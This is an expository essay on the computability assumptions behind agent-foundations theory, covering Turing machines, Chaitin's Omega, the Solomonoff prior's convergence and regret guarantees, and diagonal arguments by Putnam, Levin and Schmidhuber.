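# What alignment theory assumes when it treats the world as computable

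## What it means for a world to be computable

Agent foundations is a part of AI safety research that studies reasoners and agents as mathematical ideals, often with no limit on time or memory. In many of its models, a hypothesis about the world is a computer program. The best-known example is the Solomonoff prior, which considers every program that could have produced the observations so far and gives more weight to shorter ones. Such a model seems to need a world that some program could have produced. *A Technical Introduction to Solomonoff Induction without K-Complexity*, an explainer written with the alignment research organisation Iliad, makes this premise explicit by starting from "the minimal assumption that our world is computed". How minimal that assumption is depends on which meaning of "computed" is intended, since some are much stronger than others.

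### Turing machines and the halting problem

Turing (1936), in *On Computable Numbers, with an Application to the Entscheidungsproblem*, compared a person calculating on paper to a simple machine. A paper tape divided into squares runs through the machine. At any moment the machine scans one square and is in one of a finite number of internal conditions. For each pair of condition and scanned symbol, a finite table specifies whether the machine prints or erases a symbol, whether it moves one square left or right, and which condition it is in next.

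Turing's first example of a machine has four conditions and prints 010101… forever. It prints 0 and moves right in the first condition, moves right again in the second, prints 1 and moves right in the third, and moves right and returns to the first condition in the fourth. The squares left blank are for rough notes, which longer calculations need. Given enough tape and time, a machine of this type can do whatever today's computers can, so "program" and "Turing machine" mean the same thing for questions of principle.

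A sequence of 0s and 1s is computable if some program prints its digits one after another without ever stalling. The binary digits of π are computable, and so is the output of a pseudo-random number generator, even if it looks patternless. Turing showed how to encode each machine's table of instructions as a whole number, so all programs, and therefore all computable sequences, can be put on one numbered list. He also described a universal machine, which reads any other machine's table from its tape and does what that machine would do.

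Some programs stop and others run for ever. The halting problem is to determine, for any program and any input, whether the program stops on that input. No program can solve it. If one could, we could use that program, the checker, to build a program q that takes the text of any program p as its input. First q runs the checker to find out whether p would stop if it received its own text. If the answer is yes, q goes into an endless loop. If the answer is no, q stops. When q receives its own text, it stops exactly if it does not stop, which is a contradiction, so the checker cannot exist.

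Textbooks usually credit Turing with the self-referential proof that the halting problem is undecidable. Hamkins and Nenu (2024), in *Did Turing prove the undecidability of the halting problem?*, found neither the problem nor that proof in his 1936 paper, whose machines are meant to run for ever. Turing did prove a close equivalent, that no program can decide whether a given machine will ever print a given symbol. Stephen Kleene published the self-referential proof in 1952, and Martin Davis named the halting problem in 1958.

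The halting problem gives an example of an uncomputable sequence. The nth digit is 1 if the nth program in a numbered list of all programs stops, and 0 if it does not. The sequence is precisely defined and not random, but no program can print it.

The standard example, though, is Chaitin's Omega, after the mathematician Gregory Chaitin. Feed a universal machine random bits until it has a complete program, then let the program run. Omega is the probability that it ever stops. As a formula, which *Irreversibility and randomness* (2025) gives in a footnote,

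$$\Omega = \sum_{p \text{ halts}} 2^{-|p|},$$

where |p| is the length of program p in bits. (The programs in the sum mark their own ends, so none is the beginning of another, which keeps the total from exceeding 1.)

In binary, Omega is a sequence of 0s and 1s. No program prints it, because its first n digits would settle the halting problem for every program of up to n bits. We could run all programs side by side and add $2^{-|p|}$ to a running total whenever a program p stops. Once the total reaches the number given by the first n digits, less than $2^{-n}$ remains to be added. A program of n bits or fewer that stopped later would add at least $2^{-n}$, so any such program still running will never stop. *Irreversibility and randomness* notes that a consistent theory as strong as the usual axioms of set theory can prove the values of only finitely many of Omega's digits.

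### Why a coin does not break the assumption

If a fair coin is tossed forever, the chance that the first n tosses match a sequence chosen in advance is $2^{-n}$. This shrinks to zero as n grows, so each infinite sequence has probability zero. The computable sequences can be put in a list, so the probability of getting any of them is a sum of zeros, which is zero. The coin therefore produces an uncomputable sequence with probability 1. If a program had to produce every outcome in a world for that world to count as computable, a world containing such a coin would, with probability 1, not be computable.

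The word "random" is part of the trouble. *Randomness?* (Landsman, 2019) argues that its meaning depends on what the speaker contrasts it with, which may be determinism, computability or compressibility. A coin's flips can be random in all of these senses and still follow a simple law, so theorists require the law to be computable rather than the outcomes.

A probability measure over sequences assigns to every finite string x the probability μ(x) that the observations begin with x. The empty string gets 1, and the probabilities of a string's two continuations add up to its own, so μ(x0) + μ(x1) = μ(x). For a fair coin, every string of length n gets $2^{-n}$. The measure is computable if some program, given any string and any whole number k, returns a fraction within $2^{-k}$ of the true probability. *An effectivization of the law of large numbers for algorithmically random sequences* (2022)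 gives this definition for repeated independent trials and notes that the measure is computable exactly when the single-trial probabilities are. The measure is therefore computable for a fair coin, and for a coin that lands heads with probability 1/3 or 1/π. It would be uncomputable for a coin that landed heads with probability Omega, because Omega is an uncomputable number and not because the tosses are random.

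*On the computability of conditional probability* (2010) shows that the computable measures are exactly the output distributions of programs that read fair coin tosses and, with probability 1, never get stuck. In this sense, a computable world is a fixed program plus a coin. The world is deterministic if the program ignores the coin. A world is uncomputable if its observations follow no computable measure.

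*Implications of computer science principles for quantum physics* (Bendersky, de la Torre and colleagues, 2014) gives an algorithm for a task related to telling from inside whether a world is computable. The algorithm receives two sequences, one from a computer running an unknown program and one from a fair coin, and has to determine which is which. It runs all programs in parallel, for more and more steps, and halts when some program of length $ℓ$ has reproduced the first $kℓ$ digits of either sequence. The coin's sequence matches a given program's output that far with probability $2^{-kℓ}$, and there are at most $2^ℓ$ programs of that length, so the total probability of error falls off like $2^{-k}$.

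This works only because one of the two sequences is promised to be computable. Without that promise, the search may never end, and no finite record could prove a sequence uncomputable, since every finite string is the beginning of some computable sequence. Omega is the most famous specific sequence that passes every effective test of randomness for a fair coin. A world that showed its inhabitants the digits of Omega would be uncomputable by definition, but no such test could distinguish those digits from fair coin flips.

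### Levels above the computable

Some uncomputable things are harder to approximate than others. The running total in the argument about Omega rises towards Omega and never exceeds it, but we can't tell from the calculation at any stage how much is missing. A quantity that some program can approximate from below in this way is called lower semicomputable. The Solomonoff prior is lower semicomputable.

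Limit-computable quantities form a broader class. The program's estimates may move up and down, and they settle after a finite number of revisions, but the program never indicates which revision is the last. For example, as the running total for Omega grows, a carry can flip a digit from 0 to 1 and later back again. By contrast, each digit of the halting sequence needs at most one revision, because it starts at 0 and changes to 1 only if the corresponding program halts.

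Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction*, objected to treating such quantities as computable for practical purposes, because anyone who needs a prediction now has to stop the approximation somewhere. If the stopping rule is a program, the result is an ordinary computable predictor, without the special guarantees of the ideal one. If the rule is not a program, the ideal predictor remains uncomputable.

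An oracle machine is a Turing machine with an extra device that answers questions of a fixed type in a single step. A halting oracle correctly answers whether any given program stops. A machine with a halting oracle can compute all the limit-computable sequences and no others. The idea involves no contradiction. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Church-Turing Thesis* (1997) describes an imaginary machine that performs each step in half the time of the one before. It writes 0 on an answer square, simulates the program in question, and changes the 0 to 1 if the program stops. If the first step takes one moment, the square holds the right answer after two moments, even if the simulation had infinitely many steps. A machine with a halting oracle still cannot solve the halting problem for machines that use the same oracle, because the proof about q applies to them word for word. A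 stronger oracle can solve that problem, but the machines that use it have their own unsolvable halting problem, and the same is true at every level.

### Three claims that are easy to run together

"The world is computable" is the claim about nature that the observations follow some computable measure. It matters because of realizability, the assumption that the true law is among the hypotheses to which a reasoner gives positive prior probability. Game theorists call this a grain of truth. Sterkenburg sets out the standard result. If a reasoner gives a positive weight to every measure on a countable list and predicts with the weighted mixture, and one of those measures generates the data, then the mixture's predictions converge to the true probabilities with probability 1. The guarantee covers only worlds on the list. When the list consists of all computable measures, realizability is the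 same assumption as the computability of the world. Sterkenburg considers this assumption general but still a restriction, and hard to evaluate.

"Every rival predictor is computable" restricts the predictors against which a forecaster is compared. Predictors are usually scored by log loss, the penalty $-\log_2 p$ for a forecaster who gave probability p to what then happened. Giving the actual outcome a probability of 0.9 results in a loss of about 0.15 bits, 0.5 in a loss of 1 bit, 0.1 in a loss of about 3.3 bits, and 0 in an infinite loss. A regret guarantee is a theorem that a predictor's total loss over time never exceeds that of any rival in a class by more than a fixed amount, on any sequence. It requires no assumption about where the data come from. The statistician Schervish, whom Sterkenburg quotes, joked that nature, as far as he knew, does not work under the computability restrictions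 that statisticians do. A regret guarantee against computable rivals requires only that the statisticians work under those restrictions.

"The agent is computable" is a claim about the reasoner, and it is false of many idealised agents. The Solomonoff predictor is uncomputable, even though every world in its hypothesis class is a program that takes coin tosses as input. The predictor therefore could not exist inside any of those worlds.

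The claims are not independent for an agent that is a physical part of its world. If that world is computable, so is everything that happens in it, including what the agent and its rivals do, apart from any randomness. The reverse inference fails because a computable agent can exist in an uncomputable world. For example, a laptop in a universe that contains a halting oracle can still compute only computable functions, at least until someone connects it to the oracle.

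### Two Church–Turing theses

Alonzo Church and Turing put forward the Church–Turing thesis in the 1930s as a claim about effective methods, though people often cite it in support of a computable world. An effective method is a finite list of exact instructions that a person could in principle follow with pencil and paper, without insight or ingenuity, to get the result in a finite number of steps. The thesis holds that a Turing machine can carry out every such method. The main evidence is that several very different attempts to define calculation by rule all defined the same class of functions. This is good support for the view that any prediction recipe people could write down and follow is computable.

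The agreement among definitions of computability does not support the view that nature is computable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this inference a fallacy, since the agreement concerns what people can calculate by rule and leaves open what a physical device might do. The claim about nature is the physical Church–Turing thesis. In the Encyclopedia's preferred wording, a universal Turing machine can simulate every finite physical system to any desired accuracy. The wording allows for approximation because a continuous system has states that no digital machine can represent exactly. The original thesis also gives less support to the claim about rival predictors, because it covers only effective methods and only the physical thesis rules out a rival that exploits some uncomputable physical process.

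The 2023 revision of the Encyclopedia treats the physical thesis as an open question and reports a dispute over whether genuine physical randomness would refute it. An endless run of truly random events would refute the thesis if a simulation must reproduce the actual outcomes, but randomness alone would not if the simulation need only reproduce their probabilities, as the definition of a computable measure requires.

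### Kinds of evidence

A proof can show exactly which claims about the world, the rivals and the agent a result depends on, but not whether those claims are true. Thought experiments, such as one in which an agent finds a box that behaves like a halting oracle, test whether an ideal reasoner would still respond sensibly if the world were uncomputable. The malign-prior argument, which holds that agents inside simulated universes could distort the Solomonoff prior's predictions, is informal, and a useful way to study it is to find the premises that mention computation and see what happens without them. Only physics bears directly on whether nature is computable, and it has to rely on theories rather than raw data because no finite record can settle the question. Experiments with trained models involve predictors that are certainly computable, and can measure what happens when the truth lies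 outside everything such a predictor can represent.

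## Proofs about prediction: what the Solomonoff prior guarantees in and out of a computable world

Most proofs about the Solomonoff prior concern a forecaster who watches a sequence of 0s and 1s and, before each digit appears, gives a probability that it will be a 1. Rathmanner and Hutter (2011) argue in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* that every problem of inductive inference can be put in this form. For instance, a forecaster can learn to classify images by watching a sequence in which images and labels alternate, and predicting the labels.

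### Two definitions of the prior

Imagine a universal Turing machine that reads its program from one tape and prints its output on another. It moves in one direction only on both, so it can never take back a digit. Fill the program tape with the results of fair coin tosses. The Solomonoff prior M(x) is the probability that the output begins with the string x. The tosses begin with a given program p with probability $2^{-|p|}$, where |p| is its length in bits, so

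$$M(x)=\sum_{p\,:\,U(p)=x*}2^{-|p|}.$$

The sum runs over the programs that make the machine U print x, possibly followed by more digits. It leaves out programs that only add unused bits to one already in the sum. A string of a million 1s gets a fairly high probability because a short loop prints it. A string of a million digits with no pattern gets roughly $2^{-1{,}000{,}000}$ because any program for it has to contain the digits. Hutter (2007), in *On Universal Prediction and Bayesian Confirmation*, reaches the same quantity by counting. He pads all programs to a common length, treats them as equally likely, and takes the fraction whose output begins with x. This fraction approaches M(x) as the common length grows.

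The other definition averages over hypotheses. Take a list of hypotheses $\nu_1, \nu_2, \dots$, each of which gives a probability to every finite string, and attach to each a positive weight $w_i$ so that the weights add up to at most 1. The mixture is

$$\xi(x)=\sum_i w_i\,\nu_i(x).$$

Solomonoff's prior gives a hypothesis ν the weight $2^{-K(\nu)}$, where K(ν), the Kolmogorov complexity of ν, is the length in bits of the shortest program for ν. The list contains every computable measure, along with hypotheses that leak probability. Some programs print a few digits and then run forever without printing another, and for these the probabilities of x0 and x1 add up to less than the probability of x. Hutter credits Leonid Levin with adding these hypotheses. No program can list the computable measures alone, but a program can list the larger class. M also leaks probability, so its probabilities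 for the next digit can add up to less than 1.

The definitions agree up to a constant factor, and the reason for this also drives the proofs about prediction. A universal machine can imitate any other machine T once it has read a fixed instruction q that describes T. The random tape begins with q with probability $2^{-|q|}$. When it does, the universal machine turns the remaining random bits into output exactly as T would. Write $\lambda_T(x)$ for the probability that T, running on random bits, prints a string beginning with x. Then

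$$M(x)\ \ge\ 2^{-|q|}\,\lambda_T(x)\quad\text{for every string }x.$$

Sunehag and Hutter call this property universality, or dominance, in *Principles of Solomonoff Induction and AIXI* (2011). Every computable measure is the output distribution of some program that reads coin tosses, so M dominates all of them. The mixture dominates each of its components because a sum of non-negative terms is at least as large as any one term: $\xi(x)\ge w_i\,\nu_i(x)$.

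Suppose the instruction for "a coin that lands heads one time in three" takes 20 bits. Then M gives every string, of any length, at least about a millionth of the probability that this coin gives it. The instruction's length depends on the choice of universal machine, and another machine might need 500 bits for the same coin. Hutter lists this dependence among the weaknesses of the theory, since it makes predictions from short sequences almost arbitrary.

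### The convergence guarantee

Suppose the digits come from a true law μ. The forecaster's excess loss on a string x is its log loss minus the log loss of a forecaster who knew μ. This difference is $\log_2\big(\mu(x)/\xi(x)\big)$.

1. The expected excess loss over n predictions is a sum of n gaps, one for each prediction. Each gap (a Kullback–Leibler divergence) measures how far the forecast is from the true probability, and it is zero only if they agree.
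2. Each gap, in units of natural logarithms, is at least twice the square of the difference between forecast and truth. This is Pinsker's inequality.
3. By dominance, $\mu(x)/\xi(x)$ is never more than $1/w_\mu$, so the total excess loss is at most $\log_2(1/w_\mu)=K(\mu)$ bits.

Putting the steps together gives

$$\mathbb{E}\sum_{t=1}^{\infty}\big(\xi(1\mid x_{<t})-\mu(1\mid x_{<t})\big)^2\ \le\ \frac{\ln 2}{2}\,K(\mu),$$

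where $x_{<t}$ stands for the digits before the t-th. Bauwens and Kuznetsov (2026), in *Solomonoff induction of selected bits and online classification*, state the bound for M in this form, with an added constant for the choice of machine. The sum on the left has infinitely many terms and a finite total, so with probability 1 the errors shrink to zero. If K(μ) is 20 bits, the total is at most 6.9. The expected number of forecasts that miss the true probability by more than 0.1 is then below 700, in a sequence that never ends.

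The first two steps hold for any law μ, and only step 3 needs μ to be computable. If μ is not on the list, it has no weight, and the bound is infinite. In *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, Hutter (2003) includes the computability condition in his description of AIXI, an idealised agent that chooses its actions with a Solomonoff-style prior. He says the theory assumes nothing about the environment "except that it is sampled from a computable distribution". In the 2007 paper, Hutter defends the condition by saying that a non-computable physical system would overturn the Church–Turing thesis. But it would overturn only the physical version of the thesis, which is the claim in dispute.

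### The regret guarantee

The other guarantee replaces the true law with a rival forecaster. A forecaster's total log loss on a string x is $-\log_2$ of the probability it gives to the whole string, because the probabilities of successive digits multiply and their logarithms add. For any rival $\nu_i$ on the list, and any string x,

$$\begin{aligned}
\xi(x)&\ \ge\ w_i\,\nu_i(x),\\
-\log_2\xi(x)&\ \le\ -\log_2\big(w_i\,\nu_i(x)\big)\\
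&\ =\ -\log_2\nu_i(x)+\log_2(1/w_i).
\end{aligned}$$

The left side is the mixture's total loss. The last line is the rival's total loss plus a number that does not depend on x. The mixture's total loss can therefore exceed that of a rival with prior weight $2^{-20}$ by at most 20 bits, however many predictions they make.

The mixture keeps up with the rival through Bayes' rule, which multiplies the rival's weight after each digit by the probability the rival gave that digit, divided by the probability the mixture gave it. Each bit of lead the rival gains therefore doubles its weight. A weight can never exceed 1, so a rival that starts at $2^{-20}$ can lead by at most 20 bits. As its lead approaches that limit, it holds almost all the weight, and the mixture's predictions nearly match its own. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) describes hypotheses in this role as experts among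 whom the reasoner allocates trust.

The proof holds whether the string x comes from a computable law, a halting oracle, or an opponent who knows the forecaster's methods and picks each digit to make its predictions fail. It assumes no true law and uses no expected values or "with probability 1" claims. It does restrict the rivals, which have to be on the list. Demski and Garrabrant conclude that AIXI "assumes all possible algorithms are computable, not that the world is". Their conclusion fits the regret guarantee, while Hutter's 2003 statement, which seems to contradict it, fits the convergence guarantee.

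Predicting about as well as the computable forecasters is of little use if they all predict badly. Whether they do depends on how the world is uncomputable, and some uncomputable laws barely worsen their predictions.

### A coin with an uncomputable bias

Let a coin land heads with probability θ, where θ is an uncomputable number such as Chaitin's Omega. The convergence guarantee does not cover such a coin. But consider a forecaster who has no idea of the bias and averages over all possible biases equally. If x contains h heads and t tails among n tosses, this uniform mixture gives it the probability

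$$u(x)=\int_0^1 b^{h}(1-b)^{t}\,db=\frac{h!\,t!}{(n+1)!}.$$

This is an ordinary fraction, which a short program can calculate, so u is a computable measure even though nearly all the biases in the average are uncomputable. Its forecast for heads is (h+1)/(n+2), known as Laplace's rule. After 7 heads in 10 tosses, it gives 8/12.

To find how far u can fall behind the true coin, divide the true coin's probability for x by u(x):

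$$\frac{\theta^{h}(1-\theta)^{t}}{u(x)}=(n+1)\cdot\frac{n!}{h!\,t!}\,\theta^{h}(1-\theta)^{t}.$$

The part after the dot is the probability that the true coin gives exactly h heads in n tosses. It is at most 1, so u's loss never exceeds the true coin's by more than $\log_2(n+1)$ bits on any sequence. The number of heads typically falls within a range of about $\sqrt n$ values, so that probability is typically about $1/\sqrt n$. The expected excess loss is therefore about half of $\log_2 n$. For a bias near 1/2, this is about 9 bits after a million tosses and 14 after a billion. Someone who knew the bias exactly would still lose about a million bits over the first million tosses, because the coin is random.

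M dominates u, so M's excess loss exceeds u's by at most a constant, the length of the instruction for u. M can predict well even though θ is uncomputable, because a finite number of tosses reveals only a few of θ's digits. After n tosses, the frequency of heads determines the bias to within about $1/\sqrt n$, which is roughly the first $\tfrac12\log_2 n$ binary digits. Rounding θ to that many digits gives predictions about as good as those from θ itself. The excess loss still keeps growing very slowly when θ is uncomputable, whereas for a computable bias it stays below a fixed number of bits.

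Hutter proves a general version. Write $D_n(\mu\|\rho)$ for the expected excess loss of a forecaster ρ over n digits when the true law is μ, in natural units. For every law μ, computable or not, and every computable forecaster ρ,

$$D_n(\mu\,\|\,M)\ \le\ D_n(\mu\,\|\,\rho)+K(\rho)\ln 2+\text{constant}.$$

If some computable forecaster's excess loss grows more slowly than the number of digits, M's average excess loss per digit goes to zero. This covers most of the models that statisticians use, since learning d adjustable parameters typically adds about $\tfrac d2\log_2 n$ bits of loss over n digits. For example, if each binary digit depends on the three before it, the model has eight probabilities. Even if all eight were uncomputable, M's excess loss after a million digits would be only about 80 bits, plus a constant.

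Hutter writes in his abstract that universal prediction "performs well (actually better)" in non-computable environments, meaning better than the standard mixtures over continuous parameters. The bound gives no reason to expect good predictions where every computable forecaster does badly, and such worlds are easy to define. One such world displays the digits of Omega one after another, instead of using Omega as a bias. A forecaster who knew the law would lose nothing. But Omega passes every effective test of randomness, so M can beat fair-coin odds by at most a fixed number of bits and loses about one bit per digit forever.

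The halting sequence, whose nth digit is 1 if the nth program stops, is also uncomputable, yet M predicts it very well. To print its first n digits, a program needs only n and the number of 1s among those digits. It runs the first n programs side by side until that many have stopped, and the rest never will. The two numbers take little more than $2\log_2 n$ bits, so M gives the string a probability of about $2^{-2\log_2 n}$ or more. Its total loss over the first million digits is roughly 50 bits, plus a constant. M can do this because it is itself uncomputable. How well M predicts an uncomputable world therefore depends more on how much information each digit adds than on the fact that no program could have produced the sequence.

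### Patterns in a sequence that is otherwise arbitrary

Real data often follow a simple rule in one part and no known law in the rest. Bauwens and Kuznetsov's example is telling black-and-white films from colour films. The rule for the label is simple, but a realistic probability law over films would be enormously complex, if the idea makes sense at all. Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane (2011), in *Universal Prediction of Selected Bits*, reduced the problem to a toy case in which every even-numbered digit repeats the digit before it and the odd-numbered digits are arbitrary, and observed that any child would soon predict the even-numbered digits.

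When each even digit of a sequence copies the odd digit before it, neither guarantee settles whether the Solomonoff prior, M, learns to predict the even digits. The convergence guarantee does not apply if the odd digits follow no computable law. The regret guarantee compares M only with rivals that forecast every digit. One such rival treats the odd digits as fair coin tosses and predicts that each even digit will copy the one before it. M can never fall far behind this rival in total, but it might still do worse on the even digits if it makes up the loss on the odd ones.

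Lattimore and colleagues found that the answer depends on whether M is normalised. Without normalisation, M gives some probability to the sequence ending. They constructed a sequence in which each even digit repeats the one before it, and on which this probability repeatedly becomes large enough to keep M's probability for the correct even digit from converging to 1. Normalising M means dividing its probabilities for the two possible next digits by their sum, so that they add up to 1. The normalised version learns every computable pattern of this kind, whatever the other digits are. Nearly all earlier results about the prior had held with or without normalisation.

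The 2011 proof relied on an unpublished result and gave no rate of learning. Bauwens and Kuznetsov supplied a proof with rates. The error at each digit is the probability given to the wrong value. On a fully computable sequence with a program of k bits, the errors add up to at most k ln 2 plus a constant. For a k-bit pattern in an arbitrary sequence, the squared errors still have a finite sum, but the bound grows like $k^4\,4^k$, which is more than $10^{17}$ when k = 20. The sum of the unsquared errors can grow without limit. Over N digits, it reaches nearly the order of log N for some patterns and never grows much faster than the square of log N. Bauwens and Kuznetsov do not know whether the exponential bound is necessary in general, but they proved a bound polynomial in k for labels that a program computes within a fixed time limit.

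The obvious proof fails because it needs a rival that follows the pattern where it applies and copies M's forecasts everywhere else. No program can compute M's forecasts, so this rival is not on the list. If it were, the two would tie on the arbitrary digits, and M could lose only a fixed number of bits on the patterned ones. Kusum (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles*, repairs the proof by changing the list to forecasters with access to a reflective oracle. Such an oracle answers questions about programs that can consult the same oracle, and it randomises where any fixed answer would lead to a contradiction. One of these forecasters dominates all the others, including those that copy its forecasts. The proof then works, and the loss on the patterned digits is at most the length of the rule plus a constant, however the other digits arise.

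### What a small regret leaves open

Small regret does not guarantee some things that people want from a reasoner. For example, a reasoner might consider only two hypotheses, that a coin lands heads with probability 1/3 or that it does so with probability 2/3, and give each a weight of 1/2, when the coin is actually fair.

Each head is twice as probable under the 2/3 hypothesis as under the 1/3 hypothesis, so it doubles the odds in favour of 2/3. Each tail halves them. After n tosses the odds are

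$$\frac{P(2/3\mid x)}{P(1/3\mid x)}=2^{\,h-t}.$$

With a fair coin, the difference h − t is a random walk with steps of one. With probability 1, it returns to zero infinitely often and eventually passes every bound in both directions. After 10,000 tosses, its typical size is about 80, at which point the reasoner favors one of two false hypotheses by odds of about $10^{24}$ to 1. Later it will favor the other just as strongly, and it will keep switching between them forever.

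The regret guarantee holds throughout. Each hypothesis started with a weight of 1/2, so the reasoner never trails either of them by more than 1 bit. But each hypothesis loses about 0.085 bits more per toss than the fair coin would. In a million tosses the reasoner falls about 85,000 bits behind the fair coin, while the uniform mixture falls 9 bits behind. The reasoner's estimate of the bias stays close to 1/3 or 2/3 most of the time, while the plain average of the tosses settles at 1/2. The reasoner is also miscalibrated, since heads come up half the time when its forecast is near 2/3.

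A reasoner with the Solomonoff prior would avoid this problem, because the fair coin is among its hypotheses. If the true law is among them, its posterior weight stays above some positive level with probability 1. If it isn't, that guarantee no longer applies. With the Omega-biased coin, the weight of every hypothesis that names a single computable bias tends to zero, because the frequency of heads converges to a different value. The reasoner's forecasts are still excellent. Demski and Garrabrant note that without realizability, the posterior can oscillate forever, probabilities can be miscalibrated, and estimates of averages, hidden variables and causal structure can be wrong.

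Sterkenburg notes that for any two versions of the Solomonoff prior, such as those from two different universal machines, there are sequences on which their predictions never converge. Each version dominates the other, so their total log losses can differ by at most a fixed number of bits. Their predictions can still differ forever if one version's gains on some steps cancel its losses on others. In a computable world this has probability zero, because both sets of predictions converge to the true probabilities.

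Whether a predictor is calibrated depends partly on which rivals its regret guarantee covers. If heads came up only half the time when a forecaster said 2/3, a rival could copy all its forecasts except those near 2/3, lower these slightly, and gain on it without limit. A regret guarantee that covered this rival would rule out the failure. Kusum used this argument to prove calibration on every sequence for the predictor with a reflective oracle. The result applies to any range of probabilities that the predictor's forecasts keep falling in, with less weight on forecasts near the edges of the range. The proof does not carry over to the ordinary Solomonoff prior, because its guarantee again does not cover the correcting rival.

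Whichever rivals the forecaster is compared with, a bound on its log loss does not guarantee correct beliefs about hidden variables or causes, because log loss depends only on the probabilities of what the forecaster observes. Suppose the 2/3 coins come from one mint and the 1/3 coins from another. The reasoner in the example will be almost certain which mint its coin came from, and will keep changing its mind, even though the coin is fair and came from neither. Or suppose that two hypotheses give the same probability to every sequence of barometer readings and storms, but the barometer causes the storms in only one of them. The hypotheses differ about what would happen if someone moved the needle by hand, but observing readings and storms never changes the odds between them, even in a computable world.

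## Proofs that no prior covers every possible world

Both of the Solomonoff prior's guarantees hold only if its list of hypotheses covers the world, which is why they need the world to be computable. Larger priors relax this requirement, and some of them learn sequences on which the Solomonoff prior never does better than a coin flip. But a family of proofs, which began with the philosopher Hilary Putnam in 1963, shows that every prior anyone can define leaves out something that a slightly richer language can describe.

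### Putnam's diagonal argument

Putnam argued against Rudolf Carnap's attempt to turn inductive reasoning into a formal calculus. As Sterkenburg reconstructs the argument, Putnam required that any such calculus eventually pick up every computable pattern and that a program be able to calculate its predictions, but no predictor can meet both demands.

Neth (2022), in *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction*, writes the proof out as a recipe. Take any computable predictor p, and print a sequence D by always doing the opposite of what p favours:

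$$D_{n+1}=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if } p(1\mid D_1\dots D_n)<\tfrac12,\\[2pt] 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

D is computable because p is. At every step p gave the digit that came a probability of at most 1/2, so p loses at least 1 bit per digit forever, while a rival that runs the program for D loses nothing. The probability that p gives to the first n digits of D is at most $2^{-n}$, so p gives the whole sequence probability zero. (If p's forecast is exactly 1/2, a program that calculates it ever more accurately may never find out which side of 1/2 it is on. The program can settle for an estimate within a small tolerance, and p then still loses nearly 1 bit per digit.)

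Laplace's rule forecasts a 1 with probability (h+1)/(n+2), where h is the number of 1s among the n bits so far. For this rule, the recipe gives 010101…, the sequence that Turing's first machine prints. Whenever the counts of 0s and 1s are equal, the rule gives a 1 probability 1/2, and the recipe prints 0. The probability of a 1 then drops below 1/2, so the recipe prints 1 and the counts are equal again.

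This gap is easy to close by averaging Laplace's rule and a forecaster that is certain of 010101…, with equal weights. After six digits, the average gives the correct next digit a probability above 0.99. But the new predictor is also computable, so it has its own sequence D.

A mixture over all computable measures learns every computable sequence, so by Putnam's argument it cannot be computable. *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) applies the same argument to the Solomonoff prior M. If M were computable, Putnam's construction would produce a computable sequence D whose first n bits have probability at most $2^{-n}$ under M. But D would also be in the mixture with some positive weight w, so M would have to give those bits a probability of at least w, which is impossible once $2^{-n}$ falls below w.

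### Levin's escape

Diagonal arguments can fail when the listed programs are allowed to run forever without answering. Suppose a program could list all the computable functions that return an answer for every input, as $f_1, f_2, \dots$. The function $g(n)=f_n(n)+1$ would then be computable and would differ from every function on the list, so no program can produce such a list. If the list also includes programs that sometimes never answer, $g$ may be on the list, say as number $k$. This is not a contradiction, because $g(k)=g(k)+1$ then only means that program $k$ never answers when its input is $k$.

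Levin did the same for priors by allowing semimeasures, which are hypotheses whose probabilities can sum to less than 1. A weighted mixture of all the lower semicomputable semimeasures is itself lower semicomputable, so it is one of the hypotheses in the mixture, and it dominates all the others. Putnam's recipe fails against this mixture because it requires establishing that a probability is below 1/2, and approximating the probability from below can never establish that.

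The escape works for the probabilities of whole strings but not for predictions. To predict, a forecaster needs the ratio M(x1)/M(x). Programs can approximate both numbers from below, but as the two estimates rise, their ratio can move in either direction. Leike and Hutter proved that M's predictions are limit-computable and not lower semicomputable. Their proof uses the sequence on which unnormalised M never fully learns that each even digit copies the one before it. Sterkenburg found a shorter proof:

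1. Suppose a program could approximate from below the probability M gives to a 1 coming next.
2. Run the approximations for the strings 1, 11, 111 and so on side by side until one of them exceeds 1/2. This must happen, because 111… is computable and M learns it. Print that string of 1s, followed by a 0.
3. Do the same with everything printed so far, followed by more and more 1s. Again M must come to expect another 1, and again a 0 follows.

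The result is a computable sequence with infinitely many 0s, each occurring where M assigns probability greater than 1/2 to a 1. But M's predictions converge to the correct bits on every computable sequence, so the supposed program cannot exist.

Leike and Hutter worked out the levels for several versions of the prior.

| Version of the prior | Probability of a string | Prediction of the next digit |
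|---|---|---|
| M | lower semicomputable | limit-computable |
| M, normalised | limit-computable | limit-computable |
| M without programs that stop printing | not limit-computable, for some universal machines | not limit-computable, for some universal machines |

The last row shows why Levin's leaky hypotheses are hard to do without. Removing the programs that stop printing requires identifying them, which is harder than solving the halting problem. Leike and Hutter consider limit-computability the minimum requirement for a useful ideal, since an ordinary machine can approach nothing less computable. A limit-computable predictor has what they call an anytime algorithm, meaning a user can interrupt it at any moment and get a provisional answer.

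### Larger priors

Schmidhuber, in *Algorithmic Theories of Everything* (2000), built larger priors from machines that, unlike the one behind M, may change what they have already printed. An "enumerable output machine" may revise its output only if the new version comes later in alphabetical order, so the binary number the output represents never falls. A short program on such a machine can print the running total that rises towards Chaitin's Omega.

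On a world that displays the digits of Omega, M keeps losing about 1 bit per digit. A prior that feeds random bits to an enumerable output machine loses only a fixed number of bits in total, roughly the length of the short program that outputs those digits. Schmidhuber also proved that this prior belongs, up to a constant factor, to the class of measures it dominates, so Levin's solution also works for this larger class.

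It does not work for all limit-computable priors. Schmidhuber's most general machines may rewrite any digit any finite number of times, and some strings have short programs on these machines but none on enumerable output machines. He includes a proof by Marcus Hutter that no limit-computable prior over finite strings dominates all the others. Suppose P did. Number the strings and cut the list into blocks of 1, 2, 3 and more strings. The least probable string in the nth block has at most 1/n of the block's probability. Let Q give that string n times what P gives it, and give the other strings in the block nothing. Q's total is no larger than P's, but Q exceeds P by a factor of n in the nth block, so no constant factor can make up the difference. Q is limit-computable as well. (Near-ties could make the choice of string flip forever, so the full proof uses longer blocks and accepts any string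 within a factor of 2 of the least probable.)

Schmidhuber treats each prior as a candidate theory of everything, and his framework allows for universes in which the apparent noise follows the halting sequence. He acknowledges that assuming a describable universe is a strong bias, because most probability distributions have no finite description. He argues that the most plausible prior for our own universe may be a narrower one that penalises histories that take long to compute.

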